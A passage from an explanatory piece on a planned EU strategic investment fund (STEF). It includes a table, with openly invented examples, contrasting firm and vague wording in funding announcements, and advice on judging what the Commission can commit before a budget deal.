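A deal under the STEF name is therefore possible in 2027, but a jointly owned fund with its own EU money and private investors is very unlikely before 2028. To tell the two apart, readers can check who legally owns the shares after the first announced deal.

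### How to read the February document

EU funding announcements often use words such as "mobilise" and "support" that fit almost any outcome. The table compares wording that would settle a point with wording that would leave it open. The examples and their numbers are invented.

| Item | Wording that shows a firm commitment | Wording that shows the matter is open |
|---|---|---|
| Public cash | "The EU will pay in €4 billion from the Competitiveness Fund between 2028 and 2034." | "STEF will draw on relevant EU programmes and national contributions." |
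| Private money | "Nine investors have signed contracts to put €6 billion into the fund." | "Investors have shown strong interest, and STEF aims to mobilise €43 billion." |
| Order of losses | "All investors share losses in proportion to what they paid in." | "Public money will reduce the risk for private investors." |
| Decision-maker | "An independent committee approves each deal, and no government has a veto." | "The Commission and its partners will ensure suitable governance." |
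| Eligibility | "The head office must be in the EU, and no non-EU owner may control the company after the deal." | "STEF will support strategic European companies." |
| Ticket range | "First investments will be between €300 million and €1 billion." | "STEF will make larger investments than existing schemes." |
| Lifetime | "The fund ends after 20 years and starts selling its remaining stakes in year 15." | "STEF will provide patient capital." |
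| Reporting | "The manager will publish the price and current value of every stake each year." | "The Commission will report regularly on the investment mobilised." |

Some funding statements sound firmer than they are. "The EU will contribute €4 billion" could refer to a guarantee backed by a much smaller cash reserve. A signed private commitment may lapse if the fund doesn't reach a minimum size. Conditions such as "subject to the next long-term budget" matter more than the amount they qualify.

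If leaders still haven't agreed on the budget in February, the Commission can't give a firm figure for EU cash. It could at most propose a specific amount and name the programme and years it would come from. It doesn't need a budget deal to propose who will make the decisions, which companies qualify, who bears losses first and what the manager must publish. If the proposal is also vague on those four points, the Commission and its partners probably still disagree about what kind of fund they want.
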